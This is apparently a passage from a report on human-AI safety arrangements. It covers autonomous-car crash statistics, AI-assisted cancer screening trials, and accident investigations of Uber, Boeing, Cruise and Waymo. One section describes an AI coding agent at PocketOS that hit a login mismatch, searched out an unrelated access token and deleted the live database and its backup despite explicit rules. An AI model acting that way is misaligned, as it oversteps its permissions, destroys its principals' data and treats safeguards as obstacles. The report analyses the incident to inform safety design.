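The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, handled the reporting problem differently. Until 2025, Waymo had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers leave about half their crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They ignored damage to exposed sensors, which can disable a driverless car after a light knock.

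From 736 eligible crashes across all companies, three researchers kept 159, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The researchers judged each crash subjectively, though at least two of the three had to agree.

Both sources also give rates for injury crashes per million miles. Their totals agree closely, but their results for individual cities do not.

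| | Waymo's page: Waymo cars | Waymo's page: human drivers | Difference | IIHS: Waymo cars | IIHS: human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | −77% |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's human benchmark is about 1.45 times as high as IIHS's, roughly what the correction for unreported crashes would produce by itself. In San Francisco, it is more than five times as high, probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while IIHS averages the whole urbanised area. Waymo has a good argument for its method, but the 90% figure depends heavily on that method.

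San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's overall benchmark. If Waymo used the IIHS rate for San Francisco and raised it to include unreported crashes, its overall reduction would be about 71% instead of 82%. That is still a large reduction, but the totals in the table are nearly identical partly by coincidence.

Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, which left fewer people to get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that among fairly serious crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the 28% rose to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. But empty cars do not explain why there are fewer crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with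 airbag deployments have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries.

Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include every company. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, as did crashes in which one car turns across another's path. In rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit another vehicle. An AI model classified the crash reports, and it matched the official coding of crash type only 74% of the time. Jang's checks suggest that these errors do not explain the smaller share of single-vehicle crashes, but the checks are less conclusive for turning crashes.

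A car that brakes abruptly could cause the driver behind to run into it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars were. With only 13 such crashes, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Waymo's driving makes these collisions more common.

### What Waymo's remote staff do

These crash rates describe Waymo's whole operation, including the remote workers who help its cars. Waymo said in a letter of 17 February 2026, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published, that a car in an ambiguous situation can ask these workers for information or a suggested path around an obstacle. The car stays in control while it waits and can reject the advice. Answers usually arrive within seconds, and in most cases the car has already resolved the problem by then.

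Nobody watches the cars continuously or drives them remotely. One tool lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by the date of the letter they had used it only in training. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio can work only while few cars need help at once. About half of the workers are in the Philippines, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that no other company in the senator's inquiry used overseas staff. A US-based team handles collisions, the police and towing.

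A Waymo car acts alone when a child runs into the road, because no remote worker could respond in time. When it requests help to pass a blocked lane, it and the remote staff briefly work as a team. Remote staff may prevent some crashes indirectly, for example by helping a car leave a dangerous place. Waymo would not tell the senator how often its cars request help, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the crash record is due to these workers.

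The cars can also receive bad advice. Every company in the inquiry claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but Senator Markey's office says that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

### Partial automation with a driver watching

Many new cars can steer and keep their distance on a motorway while the driver supervises. To find out whether this prevents crashes, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which is affiliated with IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. It used the same make of car without the feature as the baseline, which is a closer match than the average driver.

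According to IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without it. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction. For BMW and Mini cars, the reduction was 13% with emergency braking and 25% when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation again brought no significant further reduction.

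Many insurance claims come from low-speed collisions on streets where drivers rarely use partial automation, so claims data could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore examined police-reported crashes of the same Nissan and BMW models in 17 states. The study focused on motorways and similar roads, and on the kinds of crash these systems might prevent.

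Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Rogues with only emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. The apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch it on, so something else about these cars or their owners must have contributed.

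Headlights are one possible explanation for the differences in crash rates, which were greatest in the dark. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. For the BMW and Mini cars, Cicchino found no significant reduction in crashes from drifting out of a lane.

These results are weak evidence that partial automation has no effect on crash risk, because neither study had data showing whether the system was on at the time of a crash. If drivers use it only occasionally, a modest benefit or harm might not show up in the data. The cars also date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform better. Still, Cicchino cites a separate study of General Motors' Super Cruise that also found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

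Tesla publishes much more favourable numbers for its newer system, which also requires the driver to supervise. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites Tesla's figures of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system on and about 0.7 million for the average US driver, but criticises such disclosures for using average driving as the baseline instead of similar cars and drivers. An earlier Tesla comparison had this kind of problem. Cicchino describes how Goodall adjusted the company's Autopilot figures for the amount of motorway driving, where crashes are rarer, and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

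Features that intervene only in an emergency have a better record. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes HLDI's study of Mazda cars from 2015 to 2023. Cars with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and cars with the fullest package of safety features had 39% fewer. The fuller packages also contained newer versions of each feature, so having more features does not explain the whole improvement. Adding an alert for tired or distracted drivers made no measurable difference, perhaps because it rarely came on.

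Emergency braking divides the work in almost the opposite way to partial automation. The person drives, stays in practice and knows what is happening, and the machine brakes without permission in the last second or two before a likely crash. This fits Bainbridge's argument for automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds.

Waymo's 82% figure and the lack of a benefit from partial automation come from evidence too different to show that the driver is the problem. Waymo's figures cover a different technology on city streets and use all drivers as the comparison, while Cicchino studied much older systems on fast roads and compared cars of the same model.

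### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Medical researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning patients to each arrangement. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial did this in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for almost 106,000 women.

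In the standard arm of MASAI, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other arm, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared a human-AI team with a team of two people.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew later. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (93 cancers).

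The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if its interval-cancer rate was no more than 20% above the standard rate. The AI-supported rate was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so it passed narrowly. The result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the 12% reduction as a benefit, but the trial did not establish that AI lowers the rate.

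The evidence that AI helps to find more cancers during screening is stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Together with the interval cancers, these yield the sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, in the AI arm and 73.8% in the standard arm. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared, was 98.5% in both arms.

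Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If some of these would never have caused symptoms, finding them would raise sensitivity without helping patients. The European panel thinks most of the benefit is real, because the extra cancers were mainly small and invasive and had not spread to lymph nodes. A comparison of deaths would be more convincing but take much longer.

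AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist. This works out to roughly 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a fall of about 45%, so almost all of the reduction came from removing the second human reader. A radiologist who sees the software's marks is not a fully independent check on the software. MASAI's results suggest that, with this software and these radiologists, the marks helped enough to make up for this lost independence.

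Large screening programmes elsewhere have had similar results, though without random assignment. In Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, and the false-alarm rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at about the same recall rate. Differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of these gains.

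### Screening with no human reader

None of these results shows what happens when software clears a mammogram by itself. Vara received certification to do this only in September 2026. A study like MASAI has to wait two years for interval cancers to appear, so comparable evidence on mammograms that no radiologist has read is unlikely before late 2028.

Tests on stored images give some idea of how AI will perform in a clinic. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes software that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine collections of mammograms. It also cites a review in which AI was clearly better than radiologists in reader studies but only about equal to them on images from consecutive screening patients. Reader studies contain many more cancers than a normal day's work and give radiologists less information than usual, so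 an advantage in these studies may disappear in a clinic.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, without a clinician interpreting the retinal photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier trial of the system on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

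The trial compared the software with specialists who graded more detailed images, not with a doctor or a human-AI team doing the same screening. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, then at the trial's error rates the software would miss 13 of them and refer about 80 healthy people to an eye specialist. The specialist can correct the unnecessary referrals but not the missed cases, because a patient whom the software wrongly clears may see nobody until the next screening.

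### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors did without AI after they had become used to it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that the rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to about 22% afterwards. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

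This comparison is the one needed to test Bainbridge's argument, because it measures how well people perform when they have to work without the automation. If routine use of AI caused the fall, hospitals would be making their staff worse at working without it, which they must do when it fails. A clinic that used AI every day would not notice the decline until the system failed, unless it switched the AI off for some examinations and recorded the results.

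The study was observational, so it does not show that AI caused the drop, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises caution for that reason. Once a centre has AI, the patients who are still examined without it may be younger or have different symptoms, and so have fewer adenomas to find. The mix of doctors may also change, or the doctors may be busier. Without similar centres that never introduced AI, it is hard to separate its effect from other changes at the same time. Even a real drop might reflect doctors paying less attention while they expect help, which they could probably reverse faster than a loss of skill.

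### Comparing a team with the AI alone

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study by Dembrower and colleagues is the closest thing in medicine to a direct comparison. Two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms from 55,581 women, and the radiologists did not see the AI's result. A high AI score sent a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The researchers could therefore count how many cancers each combination of readers would have caught.

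| First readers | Cancers flagged and later confirmed |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Adding one radiologist to the AI caught 15 more cancers, about one for every 3,700 mammograms the radiologist read. The radiologist caught cancers that the AI missed, probably in part because they read the images without seeing its answer. Whether the extra detections justify the work depends on the supply of radiologists and the number of extra false alarms.

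In the "AI alone" results, the AI did not act entirely on its own, because radiologists discussed every flagged case before they recalled anyone. Two radiologists also read every mammogram, so no woman depended on the AI to clear her. The count leaves out cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early crash rates in San Francisco. Automated cars with a safety driver had 15.7 crashes per million miles, about the same as the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. The apparent safety of driverless cars varied by company. Waymo's had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while those from Cruise, which has since closed its service, had around 60.

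Even the Waymo result is weak evidence about the value of a safety driver. It comes from only about a million driverless miles, with some 14 crashes, so the difference between 14.1 and 15.7 could easily be chance. The cars with safety drivers were also still in testing, and a company normally removes the driver only once it trusts the software and the streets. A fair comparison would run the same software on the same streets with and without a driver.

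Teoh and colleagues counted 64 police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo cars and 25 of supervised ones, but Waymo published mileage only for driverless operation. They recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

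## What accident investigations found

Accident investigations examine how a system failed, which a crash rate doesn't show. Investigators work backwards from one failure, through the safeguards that should have stopped it, to the decisions that left those safeguards weak. In two well-documented cases, involving an Uber test car and the Boeing 737 MAX, people were supposed to correct an automatic system. Two others involve driverless cars run by Cruise and Waymo. In the fifth, an AI coding agent deleted a company's database.

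### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from data and video the car had recorded. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

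| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
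| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating a person walking across the road as a new, stationary object. The failure came from the design rather than a broken sensor, which is the kind of failure ISO 21448 covers.

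Uber's engineers had also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. So when the software detected an emergency, it waited one second, without alerting the operator, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, but it could have made it less severe. A rough calculation suggests that braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Uber later changed the software to brake hard even when this could only reduce the severity of a collision.

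The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, Uber had removed a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's software and had not fully replaced it.

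The operator was the remaining safeguard. A television show was streaming from the operator's video service account throughout the trip. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering above the wheel. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award a few months earlier. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so an immediate alert would probably not have given the operator enough time to respond.

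Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The group running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber's design depended on the operator always paying attention. Cameras filmed the operators, but the NTSB found that managers rarely used the footage to check whether operators followed the rules.

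The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, with formal procedures for assessing risks and checking that its safeguards worked.

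Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, which had already settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reported. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

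### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS did not use machine learning, but the aircraft's two crashes are relevant to AI because Boeing relied on pilots to correct the software if it went wrong, and had poor evidence that they could.

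On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and after a few seconds MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

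Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Certification guidance allows major failures to be far more likely than catastrophic ones, and allows a single fault to cause them. The assumption about pilots therefore helped justify designing MCAS to rely on one sensor.

In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS in a simulator without including the faulty sensor. The tests reproduced only the way MCAS moved the aircraft's tail. In the real failures, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot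 took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. US guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the Lion Air pilots' manuals.

The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. An extra pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and the crew stopped the repeated dives by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, then landed safely at Jakarta. Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) found that the crew's written report left out some of the symptoms and how they had regained control. Maintenance staff therefore had too little information to find the fault, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. A preoccupation with failure, in Weick and Sutcliffe's sense, might have prevented the first crash.

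After that crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. The Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's control wheel by hand. When power to the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Telling people about a hazard does not ensure that they can control it. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each event, and use no more force than pilots can overcome.

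### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. The car's software had lost track of the pedestrian and mistaken the collision for a side impact. It was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, which is an ordinary way to seek a minimal risk condition and would have been sensible if the impact had been a minor one to the car's side. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver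 would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash and showed them a video of it, but did not tell them that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. In a November 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, however, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

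California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's failure to report one car's error properly made regulators doubt the rest of its safety evidence. When a car has no driver to describe what happened, outsiders depend heavily on the company for the facts.

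### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Atlanta in 2025 came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off a school bus, and drove around the front of the bus. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October 2025.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the software fault. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. The obstruction rule had not caused this behaviour before the release, but it became dangerous in combination with the new predictions.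 Perrow thought designers would struggle to foresee this kind of unplanned interaction.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems. There had been 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Because the cars shared software, Waymo could correct them all in under two weeks, an advantage over anyone trying to retrain people, but the shared software had also spread the fault.

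Austin's school district thought Waymo was fixing the problem too slowly. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), a letter dated 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of these cars may not yet have received the update. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo agreed to the recall but refused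 to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

The incidents continued, and a remote worker was involved in at least one of them. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but a worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

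This was a false override, like those in the earlier calculations. The car was right to stop, and asking for help made the outcome worse. The companies in Senator Markey's inquiry had claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but this car followed one. Correcting the software's reasoning about obstructed buses would not have fixed the worker's mistake. The NTSB's account does not explain why the worker answered "No", and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would probably take 12 to 24 months.

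Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so human drivers evidently break this law too. Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. The public figures cover only the illegal passes by Waymo's cars. A fair comparison with human drivers would also require the number of stopped school buses the cars meet.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that Waymo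 says it has received no citations since March.

Incidents continued after the update, so it did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the update, and the query came almost a year after that. Even if the update had cut weekly incidents by three-quarters, more than half of the total could still have happened after it.

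Austin's own figures suggest a smaller improvement. The district had counted 24 illegal passes by mid-January, five more than eight weeks earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. About three of those weeks were school holidays, so the rate was roughly one per school week, compared with 1.5 before, and the difference could easily be chance. Another Waymo car passed a school bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added that case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

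### PocketOS and the deleted database

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backup in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Aquino (2026) based the account in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* on an interview with PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and on his post about the incident.

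The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes away from customers' data. When its login details did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token gave full control over PocketOS's Railway account, including the power to delete. A volume in the live system had the same name as one in staging, and Railway's interface carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

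Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but nothing in the system enforced them. Pan and colleagues called for limited permissions and checks that an agent cannot waive to address this weakness. Crane was at his computer during the deletion, but learned that something was wrong only when he began receiving text messages about failing systems. The same command also destroyed the backup. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and other records, and Crane was still working to restore service thirty hours later.

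This is one side's account, and no outside investigator has tested it. Crane stresses that the set-up followed the vendors' advice, which puts the responsibility on Cursor, Anthropic and Railway. An outside investigator might have spent longer on why such a powerful token was in a file the agent could read.

According to Crane, the agent met an obstacle and looked for a way past it. An agent that treats a refusal as a problem to solve is especially dangerous when it works alone, because a safeguard that would make a cautious employee stop and ask may only lead the agent to try another route.

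### Patterns across the cases

| Case | Arrangement | Safeguard that should have worked | Why it failed | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A person watches and can take over | The operator | Was looking down, with no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds from first detection |
| Boeing | Software acts and pilots correct it | The pilots | Faced several alarms at once, and software that kept repeating its error | Seconds for each activation |
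| Cruise | The AI acts alone | The car's collision detection | Mistook the kind of collision and lost track of the pedestrian | Seconds |
| Waymo, 12 January | The AI acts alone but can ask for advice | The remote worker | Gave the wrong answer | As long as the car stayed still |
| PocketOS | The AI acts alone | Access limits and the backup | The token allowed deletion, which also removed the backup | Nine seconds |

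In both team failures, Uber and Boeing relied on people to correct a problem within seconds but did not test whether they could do so in realistic conditions. In the cases where an AI acted alone, nobody expected a person to step in that quickly. People made the important decisions earlier, when they wrote a rule for what to do after a collision or set a token's permissions, and later, when a company decided what to tell regulators or whether to keep its cars off the road during school hours.

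The Waymo case does not fully fit either pattern. The remote worker was under less time pressure than Uber's operator because the Waymo car was already in a safe state and could have waited. This is also the only one of the five cases in which a person changed a correct action by the AI into a wrong one. A company that adds human advice to an autonomous system therefore needs to measure how often that advice is wrong, as it would the software's errors.

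In all three car cases, a rule meant to prevent a nuisance made the outcome worse. Uber held back the brakes to avoid needless emergency stops, Cruise's car pulled over to avoid blocking the lane, and Waymo's cars moved to avoid obstructing a bus. Each rule was reasonable in the situations its designers had in mind. Engineers who test such a rule only by counting the nuisances it prevents may never see the rare case in which it causes harm.

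Several organisations had also given up available redundancy. Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, Boeing connected MCAS to one of two sensors, and PocketOS kept a backup that could be lost along with the original. These weaknesses had little to do with whether a person was in control. A conventional safety review could have found all of them without understanding how the AI worked.

### What case reports cannot show

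People who read an accident report already know the outcome. This produces hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were also told a supposed outcome rated that outcome as more likely than did those who weren't told how the war ended.

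The Tempe investigation shows how this can affect evidence. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same Volvo towards a colleague standing with a bicycle where Herzberg had crossed, and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. At 45 mph, a car takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there, so ten seconds would be an unfair standard for a driver who had no reason to expect anyone. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react is still sound, because the NTSB also found a clear line of sight 5.6 seconds before impact.

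Accident reports also leave out the errors that somebody caught. Suppose safety drivers face 1,000 dangerous software errors and correct 999 of them. Investigators will study the one crash and find that the driver failed. If the drivers had corrected only 500, investigators would find that the driver failed in each of the 500 crashes. The share of crashes in which a human safeguard failed therefore can't be used to measure how good the safeguard is. Similarly, the school-bus cases leave out the buses that Waymo's cars stopped for correctly, and they have to be weighed against the company's much better record on injury crashes.

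Even when investigators learn of a close call, it may be only by chance. They learned how the earlier Lion Air crew saved their aircraft because it crashed the next day. If maintenance staff had replaced the faulty sensor overnight, the close call might have been recorded only as an incomplete logbook entry.

The causes listed in a report also depend on who wrote it and how much they examined. The NTSB examined Uber's management and Arizona's rules as well as the car. Waymo's recall filing had to describe a defect, so it describes software and does not discuss staffing or the decision to keep driving during school hours. Crane's account concentrates on the products PocketOS had bought. Counting the causes across these five cases therefore does not show that organisational failures are more common in teams, because the investigators of the autonomous systems may have asked fewer questions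 about the organisation. Official bodies can also disagree about the same evidence. The NTSB publicly disputed parts of Ethiopia's final report on Flight 302, including its explanation of the faulty sensor and its treatment of the crew's actions.

Macrae's study of the Tempe crash identified ways a system can fail, but finding out how often those failures occur takes data from more than one case. Uber was already collecting some of that data. When an operator took over from the software, the car's tablet displayed two buttons for ten seconds, one for reporting a potentially hazardous situation and one for merely odd behaviour by the software. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Counting the hazardous takeovers on those trips, and checking the video of what operators were doing at the time, would have come much closer to measuring how well the human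 safeguard worked than any study of the crash.

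## How failures are attributed to people, machines and organisations

After the Tempe crash, investigators found failings by the operator, Uber and the state of Arizona, but prosecutors charged only the operator. These results are consistent because investigators ask what caused a failure, while prosecutors ask whether someone broke the law. The public also asks who is to blame. A person can cause an accident without deserving blame, and a company can owe compensation for a defect even if none of its staff were careless.

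### Why "human error" ends an inquiry too early

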